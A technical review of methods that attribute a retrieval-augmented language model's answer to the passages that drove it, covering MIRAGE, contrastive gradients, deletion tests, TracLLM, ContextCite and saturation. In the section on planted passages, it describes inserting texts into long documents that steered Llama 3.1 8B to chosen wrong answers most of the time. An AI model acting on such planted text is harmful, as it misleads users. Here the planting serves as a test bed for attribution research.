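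This rule needs no training data, but it compares each token with the others in the answer rather than with a fixed standard. At most half of an answer's tokens can score a standard deviation or more above the mean, so MIRAGE will miss many tokens if the model copied its whole answer from the documents. An answer that barely depends on the documents may still contain a token that scores well above the rest. Qi and colleagues also tested a calibrated threshold, which they chose to maximise agreement with human annotations on a separate set of examples.

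The gradient also measures dependence on the context, but it worked poorly for this first step in a test by Sarti and colleagues. They used 650 English-French translations with annotated context-dependent words, and the share of the total gradient norm that fell on context tokens was a poor guide to which words those were. KL divergence matched or outperformed measures based only on the probability of the word the model chose, and it also reflects changes in the probabilities of the alternatives.

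### Why one word and not another

The next step is to compute a gradient for each context-sensitive token. The gradient of the token's own probability or logit, the obvious choice, mixes the evidence for all the requirements a word has to meet, such as fitting the grammar and the topic.

Yin and Neubig show the problem in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input gives the highest score to "from". This makes sense because "from" needs a verb ending in "-ing" after it. But "crying" and "walking" also end in "-ing", so the score doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicted "barking" instead.

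Their remedy is to subtract the model's output for an alternative token, called the foil, before differentiating:

g* = ∇(q(target) − q(foil))

Here q is the model's output for a token, such as its logit. The vector g* can then be reduced to a score in the usual ways. The word "from" favours "barking", "crying" and "walking" alike, so its effects on the target, "barking", and on either foil largely cancel. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" stands out, because dogs typically bark and don't cry. With "walking" as the foil, "stop" stands out, because people more often want to stop a dog barking than walking. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the choice of foil determines which part of the prompt appears to explain it.

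Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive scores find better evidence by using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. "Many teenagers were helping themselves" is correct, while "Many teenagers were helping herself" is not, and the evidence for the right pronoun is "teenagers". Across 12 types of pairs and two models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally matched the known evidence better than ordinary scores, which were sometimes no better than random ones. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word. This is encouraging for retrieved documents, which can be thousands of tokens away from the answer, but the test only covered distances within a sentence.

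Choosing a foil is much harder for a free-form answer than when a grammar rule supplies one. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used contrastive targets to study errors by Qwen3 models on standard benchmarks. They looked for a foil that would put the model back on a correct path if it replaced the wrong token, and required a clear gap between the two tokens' logits. Depending on the benchmark, only 17% to 41% of the failures yielded such a pair, and the attribution scores for those pairs were informative in only some cases.

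### The target in MIRAGE

MIRAGE avoids the search for a foil by using the token that the model would have preferred at that position without the documents. For "smaller", this is "PC". If y is the answer token and y′ the foil, the score of context token j is

aⱼ = ‖∇ⱼ (p(y) − p(y′))‖₂

where ∇ⱼ is the gradient at the token's embedding. Both probabilities come from the run with the documents. The question is therefore which context tokens the model's preference for "smaller" over "PC" is most sensitive to, and in Qi and colleagues' illustration the answer is the word "few" in the first document.

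Subtracting probabilities is not the same as subtracting logits. Any of these targets has a gradient that is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual logits. The table gives the weights for the invented probabilities above, scaled so that "smaller" always has a weight of 1:

| Target | smaller | PC | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(smaller) | 1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| p(smaller) − p(PC) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
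| Logit of "smaller" − logit of "PC" | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The logit difference depends only on the two words being compared. MIRAGE's target falls between the logit difference and the ordinary probability, and it moves closer to the ordinary probability as the foil becomes less likely. If the documents had lowered the probability of "PC" to 0.001, the word's weight would be only about −0.007, and the contrast would have almost no effect. This will often happen when a document settles the question, because the model then assigns very little probability to its earlier guess.

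The formula also fails when the documents strengthen a guess the model would have made anyway. Suppose "Berlin" has a probability of 0.4 without the documents, more than any other token, and 0.99 with them. The divergence is large, so MIRAGE may well select the token. But y and y′ are both "Berlin", so the difference is zero whatever the context, and every context token scores zero. An implementation has to use another target for these tokens, such as the plain probability.

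In PECoRe, the second probability comes from the run without context, so the difference doesn't vanish when the two tokens are the same. But the context tokens aren't inputs to that run, and their gradients there are zero. Their scores are thus identical to those for the plain probability p(y), and the contrast is lost. Sarti and colleagues also tested the KL divergence itself as the target, which does preserve the comparison. With P_no-ctx constant, its gradient at the context tokens is

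∇KL = Σᵥ log(P_ctx(v) / P_no-ctx(v)) × ∇P_ctx(v)

Each vocabulary entry counts positively if the context made it more likely and negatively if the context made it less likely, so no single foil is needed. In a comparison with human annotations of the relevant context words, both gradient targets were more robust than attention weights, though all methods varied a lot from one example to the next.

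MIRAGE uses the L2 norm, which has no sign, so it may also cite a document that contradicts the answer.

### From context tokens to citations

For each context-sensitive answer token, MIRAGE keeps only the highest-scored context tokens, either the top 3 or the top 5%. It then cites every document that contains at least one of them. The citations for a sentence are the union of the citations for its tokens:

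citations(sentence) = all documents containing a context token j with aⱼ ≥ a*, for any context-sensitive token in the sentence

where a* is the cut-off for the answer token in question. In the example, "few" passes the cut-off for "smaller", so the sentence cites document 1. The two steps play different roles here. If a sentence has a context-sensitive token, the cut-off always keeps something and the sentence gets a citation, however weak the scores are. A sentence can only remain without a citation if none of its tokens passed the divergence threshold.

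Taking the union means a single word is enough for a citation. Qi and colleagues describe a question about why airlines sell more tickets than they have seats. Two of the five retrieved documents, 1 and 4, came from the same web article and had "Science ABC" in their titles. Document 1 explained overbooking, while document 4 advised passengers who had lost their seats. The answer began "According to a report from Science ABC" and continued with figures from document 1. MIRAGE cited both documents because the name in either title made the same name in the answer more likely. In another answer to the question, the word "Document" led MIRAGE to cite document 4 because the prompt labels each document with that word.

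Both citations may correctly identify what raised the probability of those words, but they don't help a reader check the seat numbers. Adding up the scores in each document and citing the one with the highest total instead would give less weight to an isolated repetition, but would favour long documents.

### Agreement with human annotators

In 2024, Qi and colleagues evaluated MIRAGE in two experiments, both with models that are small and old by current standards. The first used XOR-AttriQA, a dataset of short factual questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. A multilingual model had answered each question from retrieved documents, and annotators had judged whether each document supported the answer.

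To compute meaningful scores, Qi and colleagues needed the model to reproduce the recorded answer. The dataset did not preserve the order of the documents, so they shuffled the documents up to 200 times until the answers matched. This worked for 1,144 of the 4,720 test examples. For comparison, they used TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters that judges whether a document supports a sentence. TRUE was trained mainly for English, so they tested it with and without machine translation.

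| Method | Average agreement | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE, original languages | 68.0% | 33.8–86.5% |
| TRUE, translated into English | 84.2% | 81.7–90.5% |
| MIRAGE, uncalibrated, top 3 | 79.0% | 75.2–83.8% |
| MIRAGE, uncalibrated, top 5% | 83.4% | 80.1–89.2% |
| MIRAGE, calibrated, top 3 | 84.8% | 81.7–87.8% |
| MIRAGE, calibrated, top 5% | 86.7% | 83.0–91.4% |

Without calibration, MIRAGE came within a percentage point of an entailment model that also needed a translation system. Calibrated on 142 annotated examples, it did better than that model. But calibration picks the threshold that best reproduces human judgements, so the improvement from 83.4% to 86.7% is not evidence that the citations became more faithful.

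It is also unclear how much the gradients contributed. For the full test set, Qi and colleagues showed the model one document at a time, made it reproduce the recorded answer, and checked only whether the document shifted the model's predictions enough. This version uses no gradients, but it agreed with the annotators in 82.7% of cases without calibration and 86.9% with it. The examples differ from those in the table, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the divergence alone is enough for fairly high agreement on short answers. Other entailment models did better on the full set. One fine-tuned on a million examples reached 92.2%, and a fine-tuned version of Google's PaLM 2 reached 94.1%.

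### Citations for longer answers

The second experiment used ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with five retrieved web passages per question. Zephyr and LLaMA 2, each with 7 billion parameters, wrote answers of several sentences and added their own citations as instructed. Qi and colleagues then removed these citations and used MIRAGE without calibration to add new ones to the same text.

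These answers had no human annotations, so the citations were evaluated with TRUE. Recall is the share of sentences that follow from the documents they cite, taken together. Precision measures whether each cited document is needed for that support. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
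| Zephyr, MIRAGE top 3 | 38.3 | 46.2 | 41.9 |
| Zephyr, MIRAGE top 5% | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2, self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2, MIRAGE top 3 | 21.8 | 29.6 | 25.1 |
| LLaMA 2, MIRAGE top 5% | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE's advantage comes mostly from recall. Zephyr had left 54.5% of its sentences without a citation and LLaMA 2 62.4%, and a sentence with no citation scores zero. For LLaMA 2, precision fell so much that the overall gain was only 1.6 points. MIRAGE would have a smaller advantage over a model that follows citation instructions more reliably.

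The prompt for these answers also told the model to cite. With an ordinary prompt, MIRAGE's F1 fell to 34.1 for Zephyr and 20.6 for LLaMA 2, while the answers became somewhat more correct and more fluent. Qi and colleagues suspect that models stick less closely to the documents when not asked for citations.

The better precision of the top 5% rule is puzzling if the rule keeps 5% of the context tokens. Five passages contain hundreds of tokens, so the rule would keep far more than three, and it would cite every document that the top 3 rule cites and probably others. Extra citations ought to lower precision, but precision rose for both models. The results would make more sense if the cut-off depended on the size of the scores, so that the rule kept very few tokens when one or two stood out. Qi and colleagues define the rule only as the "Top-%" highest attribution value, but they do describe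 it as adaptive.

Both experiments measure plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. On XOR-AttriQA, a citation counted as correct if annotators thought the document supported the answer. ELI5 used an entailment model in place of annotators. Neither test checked whether the answering model had used the document, which is what MIRAGE is supposed to detect. A method that searched for supporting text without examining the answering model could have scored as well as MIRAGE, and TRUE nearly did on XOR-AttriQA.

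### Preventing or cancelling an alarm

One ELI5 question was how the bar code in a library book sets off the alarm when nobody has checked the book out. According to document 3, which was about security systems in general, someone who triggers the siren by accident can stop it by entering a code on the keypad. Zephyr wrote that false alarms "can be prevented by entering the code on the keypad" and cited document 3. TRUE also classified the document as supporting the sentence, but MIRAGE gave no citation.

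Qi and colleagues regard this as a success for MIRAGE. The sentence is unsupported because the document describes how to cancel an alarm, not how to prevent one. They think the similar wording caused TRUE's error. When Zephyr answered the question again with a different random seed, it wrote that the individual "can cancel the alarm" with a password, and MIRAGE did cite document 3.

But MIRAGE withheld the citation because no token in the sentence had a high enough divergence. It doesn't compare meanings, so it couldn't have detected that "prevent" was wrong. It's quite plausible that Zephyr misread document 3, since the wording matches closely. If so, the document caused the error, much as the passage about the Moon's radius did, and a faithful attribution should have pointed to it. Or Zephyr may have written the sentence from general knowledge of alarms, in which case leaving out the citation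 was right.

The threshold makes it hard to tell these possibilities apart. The documents may have influenced the sentence, but less than they influenced other parts of the answer. They may also have influenced an earlier sentence from which this one followed. Removing document 3 would show whether the sentence becomes less likely without it, but the case study doesn't include this test.

### MIRAGE as a baseline in later work

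Later researchers disagree about how to classify MIRAGE. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) calls it contributive, meaning that it looks for what caused the answer. In *Attributing Response to Context* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues count it among the corroborative methods, which look for support for the answer. MIRAGE is contributive in how it computes its scores, but Qi and colleagues evaluated those scores by a corroborative standard.

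Li and colleagues proposed removing one context sentence at a time and measuring how much the predictions for the answer change. They compared this with MIRAGE and other methods on three question-answering datasets, using Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models. Removing sentences gave the best accuracy for the amount of computation used. Most of MIRAGE's computation comes from the backward pass it needs for every context-sensitive token.

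The most detailed comparison is by Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*. They used two datasets in which annotators had marked the source of individual phrases in an answer. Their own method combines attention weights with a grammatical analysis that adds related words from the same clause. The table shows how often it and MIRAGE's gradient step found the right source:

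| Method and model | QuoteSum | VERI-GRAN |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient step, Qwen2 7B | 71.3% | 64.5% |
| Gradient step, Llama 2 7B | 72.2% | 59.0% |
| Attention with grammar, Qwen2 7B | 93.3% | 84.6% |
| Attention with grammar, Llama 2 7B | 94.0% | 78.2% |

These figures again measure agreement with people. The two methods were much closer when Ding and colleagues removed the passages each method had chosen and measured how much the answer's probability fell.

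Ding and colleagues also repeated the ELI5 experiment with Qwen2 and got the opposite result from Qi and colleagues. The gradient step had an F1 of 24.7, compared with 30.6 for self-citation. Its recall was slightly higher, but its precision was 18.9, compared with 30.1 for self-citation. On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, self-citation scored higher with both Qwen2 (55.3 to 42.9) and Llama 2 (53.6 to 29.5).

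However, Ding and colleagues used whole sentences as targets, apparently without first selecting the context-sensitive tokens, so their experiment was not quite a test of MIRAGE. If every "the" and "of" in a sentence can add three context tokens to the union, low precision is to be expected. The result is therefore better evidence that the selection step matters than that the gradients are poor.

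*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) reports that MIRAGE and ContextCite were about half as faithful as the other methods it tested, or less. But its evaluation measured each document's influence on each output token while assuming that MIRAGE spreads its attributions evenly over the answer. This discarded the separate scores that MIRAGE computes for each context-sensitive token.

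Abbas and colleagues didn't test MIRAGE itself, but their experiments bear on the selection step. They identified which claims came from memory by editing facts in the passages, then compared ten methods for recognising those claims without such edits. The best methods compared the model's predictions with and without context at the disputed token, as MIRAGE does, and had an average AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Similar comparisons averaged over the whole sentence reached about 0.7, so it helps to look at single tokens. Entailment models did no better than chance, even when they checked only the cited passage, which is a further reason not to treat agreement with TRUE as evidence of faithfulness.

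Abbas and colleagues found that most of the useful signal was in the prediction without context, which reflects what the model already knew, not what it used. In MIRAGE, a fact the model knows well will therefore produce little divergence and probably no citation, even if the model read it from a document. A model can know a fact and still report what the document says. In 140 cases with edited passages, about a quarter of the total, Qwen2.5 14B gave the false value but also added the one it remembered and objected to the source. The five other models did so in at most five cases each.

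## Tests of whether gradient scores find the passages the model used

Annotators and entailment models compare an answer with its documents and never look at the model that wrote it. Gradients come from the computation that gave the answer its probability, which is the main reason to expect gradient scores to be faithful. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The gradient gives the exact effect of a very small change to a token's embedding.
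2. Ranking tokens by the effects of very small changes gives the same order as ranking them by the effects of removal.
3. Adding up the scores of the tokens in each passage ranks the passages correctly.

The passages with the highest gradient scores are the ones whose removal would change the target score most if three conditions hold. The gradient must give the exact effect of very small changes to the input, ranking passages by these effects must give the same order as ranking them by the effect of removal, and summing token scores must work for whole passages. Calculus guarantees the first condition, apart from rounding errors. The other two depend on the model and the text, so they can only be tested by experiment.

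### From small changes to removal, and from tokens to passages

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, treat removal as the end of a gradual process. They give every context token a weight, which is 0 while the token is fully present and 1 when it is gone. Let F(w) be the target score when one token has weight w and all others are fully present. A Taylor expansion then gives the score after removing that token:

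F(1) = F(0) + F′(0) + F″(0)/2 + F‴(0)/6 + …

A backward pass computes F′(0) exactly for every token at once, but it computes none of the later terms. Liaw and colleagues warn that the linear part alone can underestimate the effect of a deletion. Their method estimates the later terms with additional runs of the model. This works only if those terms shrink fast enough, and measurements on a small Llama model were consistent with that condition.

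Gradient scores can rank tokens incorrectly because the higher-order terms they omit can differ a lot between tokens, so the scores may underestimate some tokens' effects more than others. For example, if a sentence settles the question, the prediction may stay steady until most of that sentence is removed. Its tokens then have small gradients, even though removing them together has a large effect.

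Gradient norms are less directly related to removal than F′(0), because they consider a small move in any direction, while F′(0) follows the path towards removal. Still, ranking by norm clearly beat random deletion on the short texts tested in *Jacobian Scopes*.

The signed effects of very small changes add, so they can be summed over the tokens in a passage. The sum of a passage's L1 norms instead reflects the largest effect that small changes to all its coordinates could have together, and each extra token increases it, whether or not the token is relevant. Suppose three tokens in a 100-token passage contain the answer and score 0.20 each, while the other 97 score 0.010 each. The total is 1.57. An irrelevant passage whose 100 tokens score 0.016 each has a total of 1.60 and ranks higher.

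Some evidence suggests that removal effects add up. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) removed single sentences from HotpotQA contexts and summed the effects for each paragraph. These sums had a correlation of 0.97 with the effects of removing whole paragraphs. The test did not cover norms, and removal effects can't add up this way when a paragraph states the same fact twice.

### How the tests work

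A deletion test removes the highest-scored tokens or passages and measures how far the target score falls. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute the fall for the k highest-scored passages:

top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k passages, Q)

A larger drop means the method found passages that the answer depended on more. When k is 1, no method can beat removing each passage in turn, because that measures the drop directly.

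Other deletion tests continue until nothing is left and use the results from every step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), for example, replaces the sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, highest-scored first, and plots the answer's probability after each step. The RISE score, from work on image classifiers, is the area under such a curve, rescaled to run between 0 and 1. A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. An insertion version restores the passages in order of their scores, in which case a large area is good.

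Suppose a context has four passages, and deleting them in order lowers the rescaled response from 1 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and finally 0. The area under the curve is 0.24. An order that starts with two irrelevant passages might give 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, with an area of 0.64.

RISE depends only on the order of the scores, as *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) points out. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) also uses their size. After each deletion, it compares the share of the total score still in the prompt with the share of the response that remains, and penalizes any gap. In the example, the first deletion removed 70% of the response, so a method that gave that passage 70% of the total score has no gap at this step. If the method gave it 30%, the gap is 0.4, although RISE is the same in both cases.

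Deleting the top passages barely tests the other scores, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues also test whether the scores predict the answer's probability when a random subset of passages is removed. For each of these ablations, they add up the scores of the remaining passages. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation, across ablations, between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities.

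Evidence recovery tests start with a list of passages known to have mattered and measure what share of them a method ranks at the top (recall). Researchers often also report precision, the share of top-ranked passages that are on the list. Such a list is hard to get. If annotators write it, the test measures plausibility. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel instead removed each passage in turn and listed those whose removal had an unusually large effect, but this misses evidence that appears in more than one passage.

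Planted evidence avoids both problems. Researchers insert a text that leads the model to an answer it would not otherwise give, and check that the model gives that answer. They then know which text caused the answer, though the context is somewhat artificial.

### Objections to deletion tests

Removing single words leaves broken sentences, which are rare in a model's training data. The answer may become less likely because the text is strange, even if the removed words contributed nothing. This matters less when a test removes whole passages, since the remaining text still looks like ordinary retrieved text.

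Huang and Chan discuss a softer kind of test, which requires scores between 0 and 1. Soft-NS keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise replaces it with zeros. If the scores are good, the prediction should hardly change. Soft-NC does the reverse and zeroes high-scored tokens, so that good scores should change the prediction a lot. Both measure the change with the Hellinger distance between the original probabilities P and the new ones P′:

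H = √(½ Σᵥ (√P(v) − √P′(v))²)

The sum runs over the vocabulary. With H₀ for the distance when all embeddings are zero, the two measures are

Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H) / H₀

Soft-NC = H / H₀

where H comes from keeping the high-scored tokens in Soft-NS and from zeroing them in Soft-NC.

Huang and Chan show that these measures treat dense and sparse scores unequally. The expected number of tokens that Soft-NS keeps is the sum of the scores, so a method with generally high scores keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the established gradient methods kept 18 to 21. Random scores also rated better as explanations of the model, with a Soft-NS of 0.132 compared with 0.086 to 0.089 for the gradient methods.

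Their remedy is to make every method keep the same expected share π of the text. They raise all scores to a power α, which leaves the order unchanged, and choose α so that the average of the new scores is π:

(s₁^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

For instance, the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.04 average 0.285. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.45. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

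With this correction, plain gradients beat random scores at finding tokens worth keeping. Averaged over five datasets, the areas were 0.500 against 0.427 for one model and 0.467 against 0.365 for the other. At finding tokens whose removal matters, plain gradients scored higher than random with one model (0.878 against 0.779) and slightly lower with the other (0.490 against 0.499). Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan could not tell whether this was because the models need much of the text to do the task at all or because the methods rank the top tokens in the wrong order.

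The correction makes comparisons fairer, but the first objection still applies. Huang and Chan acknowledge that a prompt with random embeddings set to zero is no more natural than one with missing words.

### Planted passages in long documents

The most damaging result for gradient scores comes from Wang and colleagues, who developed TracLLM to trace answers back to passages in long contexts. They used 100 documents from each of three datasets: stories from NarrativeQA (about 18,400 words on average), combined Wikipedia paragraphs from MuSiQue (11,200 words) and meeting transcripts from QMSum (10,600 words). At five random places in each document, they inserted a short text that steered the model towards a particular wrong answer.

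There is good evidence that the planted texts caused the wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B never gave those answers without the planted texts. With three planted texts per document, it gave them in 77% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. Removing the five passages that TracLLM ranked highest lowered the rate to between 0% and 3%.

To compare the methods, Wang and colleagues split the documents into 100-word passages and had each method pick five. A pick counted as correct if the passage contained any part of a planted text. The gradient method scored each passage by the sum of its tokens' L1 norms.

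Most alternatives to gradient attribution change the context and rerun the model. One method computes the answer's probability with a single passage as the whole context. Leave-one-out removes one passage from the full context. Shapley values average the effect of adding a passage to different sets of other passages. TracLLM applies all three to groups of passages. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats this until only single passages remain, so the number of model runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of passages.

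| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 7–11 |
| Asking the model to cite | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 2–3 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 4–5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 182–464 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 418–1,043 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 362–648 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 359–645 |

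The first three columns of numbers show precision. The gradient's precision of 0.05 to 0.08 is close to chance, since five passages picked at random would have a precision of about 0.03 to 0.06. This estimate uses the documents' length, roughly 110 to 190 passages, and the number of passages per document that contained planted text. TracLLM's precision and recall imply that this number was about six, since a text can straddle two passages.

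The second experiment used sets of 50 texts retrieved for a question, usually including five planted ones, so random guessing would have a precision of about 0.10. The gradient had a precision of 0.11 on Natural Questions, 0.13 on MS MARCO and 0.33 on HotpotQA, and only the HotpotQA result is clearly better than guessing. TracLLM had 0.89, 0.78 and 0.80 on the same datasets.

The gradient's one advantage in these tests was speed. It took 7 to 11 seconds per document, while leave-one-out, Shapley values, ContextCite and TracLLM took 3 to 17 minutes. But scoring each passage separately took only 4 to 5 seconds and was about as precise as TracLLM. It was that precise because every planted text was sufficient by itself. When Wang and colleagues used pairs of texts that worked only together, with GPT-4o mini as the model, scoring passages separately found 14% of the relevant passages in MuSiQue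 documents, while TracLLM found 95%.

The gradient's results also depended heavily on the model. On the same three datasets, its precision was 0.08 to 0.12 with Qwen2 7B, 0.10 to 0.26 with Gemma 3 1B, and 0.32 to 0.42 with GLM-4 9B. With GLM, it did better than both leave-one-out and asking the model to cite, but TracLLM's precision was still at least 0.91.

### Gradients as a baseline elsewhere

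Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with nearly the same gradient score. They took the gradient of the log-probability of one answer sentence and scored each passage by the L1 norm of that gradient over the passage's token embeddings, which equals the sum of the tokens' L1 norms. Each passage was a single sentence. They tested Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 mini on HotpotQA questions, questions to be answered from whole Wikipedia articles, and news summarisation, with contexts of up to about 8,000 tokens.

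ContextCite matched or outperformed the gradient norm on both the top-k drop and the LDS, even with only 32 ablations. The L2 norm and signed gradient times input both did slightly worse than the L1 norm. ContextCite has an advantage on the LDS because it fits its scores to random ablations, and the LDS measures how well a method predicts the effects of such ablations. But the comparison is still relevant to whether the effects of small changes predict the effects of removal. A few dozen sampled removals were generally better than the gradient for ranking passages by the effect of removing them.

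A signed score gave better results on much shorter contexts. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, averaged gradient times input over the tokens of each passage, so long passages had no advantage. Each set of ten passages included correct, false and irrelevant ones. The target was always the correct answer, even if Llama 3 8B would have written a different one. The table shows how well each method chose its top passage, on a scale from 0 to 100. If passages are graded only as correct or incorrect, this is the percentage of questions for which the top passage was correct.

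| Method | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 31.5 | 29.1 | 29.9 |
| Gradient times input | 49.9 | 50.6 | 59.1 |
| Asking the model to rank | 76.3 | 28.4 | 31.9 |
| Random removals | 93.3 | 78.2 | 91.7 |

The gradient beat attention on every dataset and was the second-best method on two. It was far behind the method of Xu and colleagues, which fits scores to 64 random removals, much as ContextCite does. The correct passages came from the benchmark, so the test doesn't directly measure what the model used.

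Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied the effect of prompt length in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025). They hid a made-up password in irrelevant text, asked the model for it, and computed the "hit ratio", the share of the total score that fell on the system prompt, the question and the sentence containing the password. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B. "Even split" means every token gets the same score.

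| Prompt length in tokens | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 7.20% | 2.40% | 1.44% | 0.72% |
| Gradient norm | 10.22% | 3.23% | 2.41% | 1.17% |
| Gradient norm relative to even split | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution becomes less accurate as prompts get longer. The hit ratio does fall sharply, but it would do so for any method that gives irrelevant tokens a roughly constant score, because longer prompts contain more of them. Relative to an even split, the gradient norm was poor at every length and no worse at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000. The best of the other established methods, which learns how much each attention head matters, rose from 2.8 to 7.8 times the even split.

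The hit ratio also penalises dense scores, since small values on thousands of tokens add up even if the relevant tokens rank first. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in a second experiment that used only the ranking. They removed the lowest-scored tokens from long question-answering prompts and checked whether the model could still answer. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3 14B answered 79.6% of the questions correctly using the gradient norm and 45.5% with equal scores for all tokens. With 90% removed, it answered 41.0% and 3.6% correctly.

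The gradient ranking was very informative about which tokens the model could do without, even in long prompts, but it was less good at picking out the few that mattered most. With only 5% of the tokens left, accuracy with the gradient ranking was 10.1%, compared with 36.2% for the method based on attention heads and 51.2% for Zhang and colleagues' own method, which learns how much extra attention to give each token.

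### Why the citation results looked better

Before calibration, MIRAGE's citations agreed with human annotators in about 83% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with a precision of 0.06. None of these experiments isolates the reason for the discrepancy, and most explanations are conjecture.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the gradients of individual tokens become noisy in long contexts, but they did not test this. GLM-4 had a precision of 0.42 on documents where Llama had 0.06, so length alone cannot explain Llama's failure. The ratios in the password experiment also stayed steady, with no sign that the gradient norm deteriorates with length. The number of competing passages may matter more. Among more than a hundred irrelevant passages, a few are likely to have high totals by chance, but this is unlikely when an answer is based on five documents.

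Summing unsigned scores could make this worse, because a long stretch of weak scores can outweigh a strong one. MIRAGE's scores are also unsigned, but it avoids this problem because it never sums over a whole passage. This explanation is also conjecture, and one could test it by scoring each of TracLLM's passages by its highest token score. Restoring the sign would probably not be enough, because signed gradient times input did worse than the L1 norm in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments.

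The target of the gradient may also explain the difference. MIRAGE computes a separate gradient for each context-sensitive token, while TracLLM's baseline computed one for the whole answer, so effects on different tokens can cancel out. But the prompt specified short answers, so little may have canceled out.

The repetition of the planted text probably contributed too. Wang and colleagues blame the five copies for leave-one-out's low precision, and a very small change to one copy may affect the answer as little as removing it. They tested fewer copies only for TracLLM and for scoring each passage alone, so it's unclear how much the gradient's results would have improved with fewer copies.

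The difference in what the tests measure is better documented. MIRAGE's annotators judged whether passages supported the answers, which a method can often detect from the texts alone. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), a measure of semantic similarity matched reference answer sentences to their source passages 93% of the time, even with similar-looking distractors. According to the paper, finding a sentence's source is not the same as measuring support as people judge it. Neither finding the source nor measuring support shows that a model used the passage.

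Ranking passages by their similarity to the answer also works on planted texts, because they tend to contain the answer. Wang and colleagues got a precision of 0.72 this way on MuSiQue. The planted texts were therefore fairly easy to find without looking inside the model, so the test's difficulty is less likely to explain the gradient's result.

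## Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient score measures sensitivity, which is how fast the target score changes when a token's embedding changes very slightly. Someone who asks which passages drove an answer usually wants to know the effect of a larger change, such as removing those passages. Measuring that effect requires a second prompt for comparison, called the reference input, such as the same prompt with the context tokens masked. The contribution of a token or passage is its share of the difference between the target scores of the two prompts.

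Sensitivity and contribution can differ so much that passages with a gradient of zero account for the whole answer. Two small examples show how this happens and are also useful for checking the corrections researchers have proposed.

### Saturation and redundancy

Suppose a passage raises a logit z from 0 to 10, and the answer has the probability

p = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With the passage, p is 0.99995. The slope at this point is p(1 − p), or about 0.00005, so the linear approximation predicts that taking z back to 0 would lower p by about 0.0005. In fact p would fall to 0.5, a drop about 1,100 times as large. The function has saturated, meaning that it is nearly flat at this point.

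The slope of the log-probability is just as small here, even though removing the passage lowers the log-probability by 0.69. Log-odds undo saturation only in the last step of the computation, but a network can saturate in any layer.

Saturation can reverse the ranking of passages if it happens in an earlier layer, though not if it happens only in the last step. Suppose F = sigmoid(a) + 0.1b, where passage A raises a from 0 to 10 and passage B raises b from 0 to 1. Removing A lowers F by 0.5 and removing B lowers it by 0.1, but gradient times input gives A a score of 0.0005 and B a score of 0.1.

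Redundancy can also produce a gradient of zero. Suppose two passages state the same fact, and either is enough for the answer. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the passage is present and 0 if it is absent, and let

F = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

With both passages present, F is 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is 0, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is also 0 by symmetry. Removing either passage alone leaves F at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Gradients therefore miss redundant evidence, just as single deletions do. This case is probably common, because search results often contain several documents on the same fact.

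### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. Instead of taking the gradient only at the original input x, the method averages it along the straight line from the reference input x′ to x, then multiplies by the distance:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

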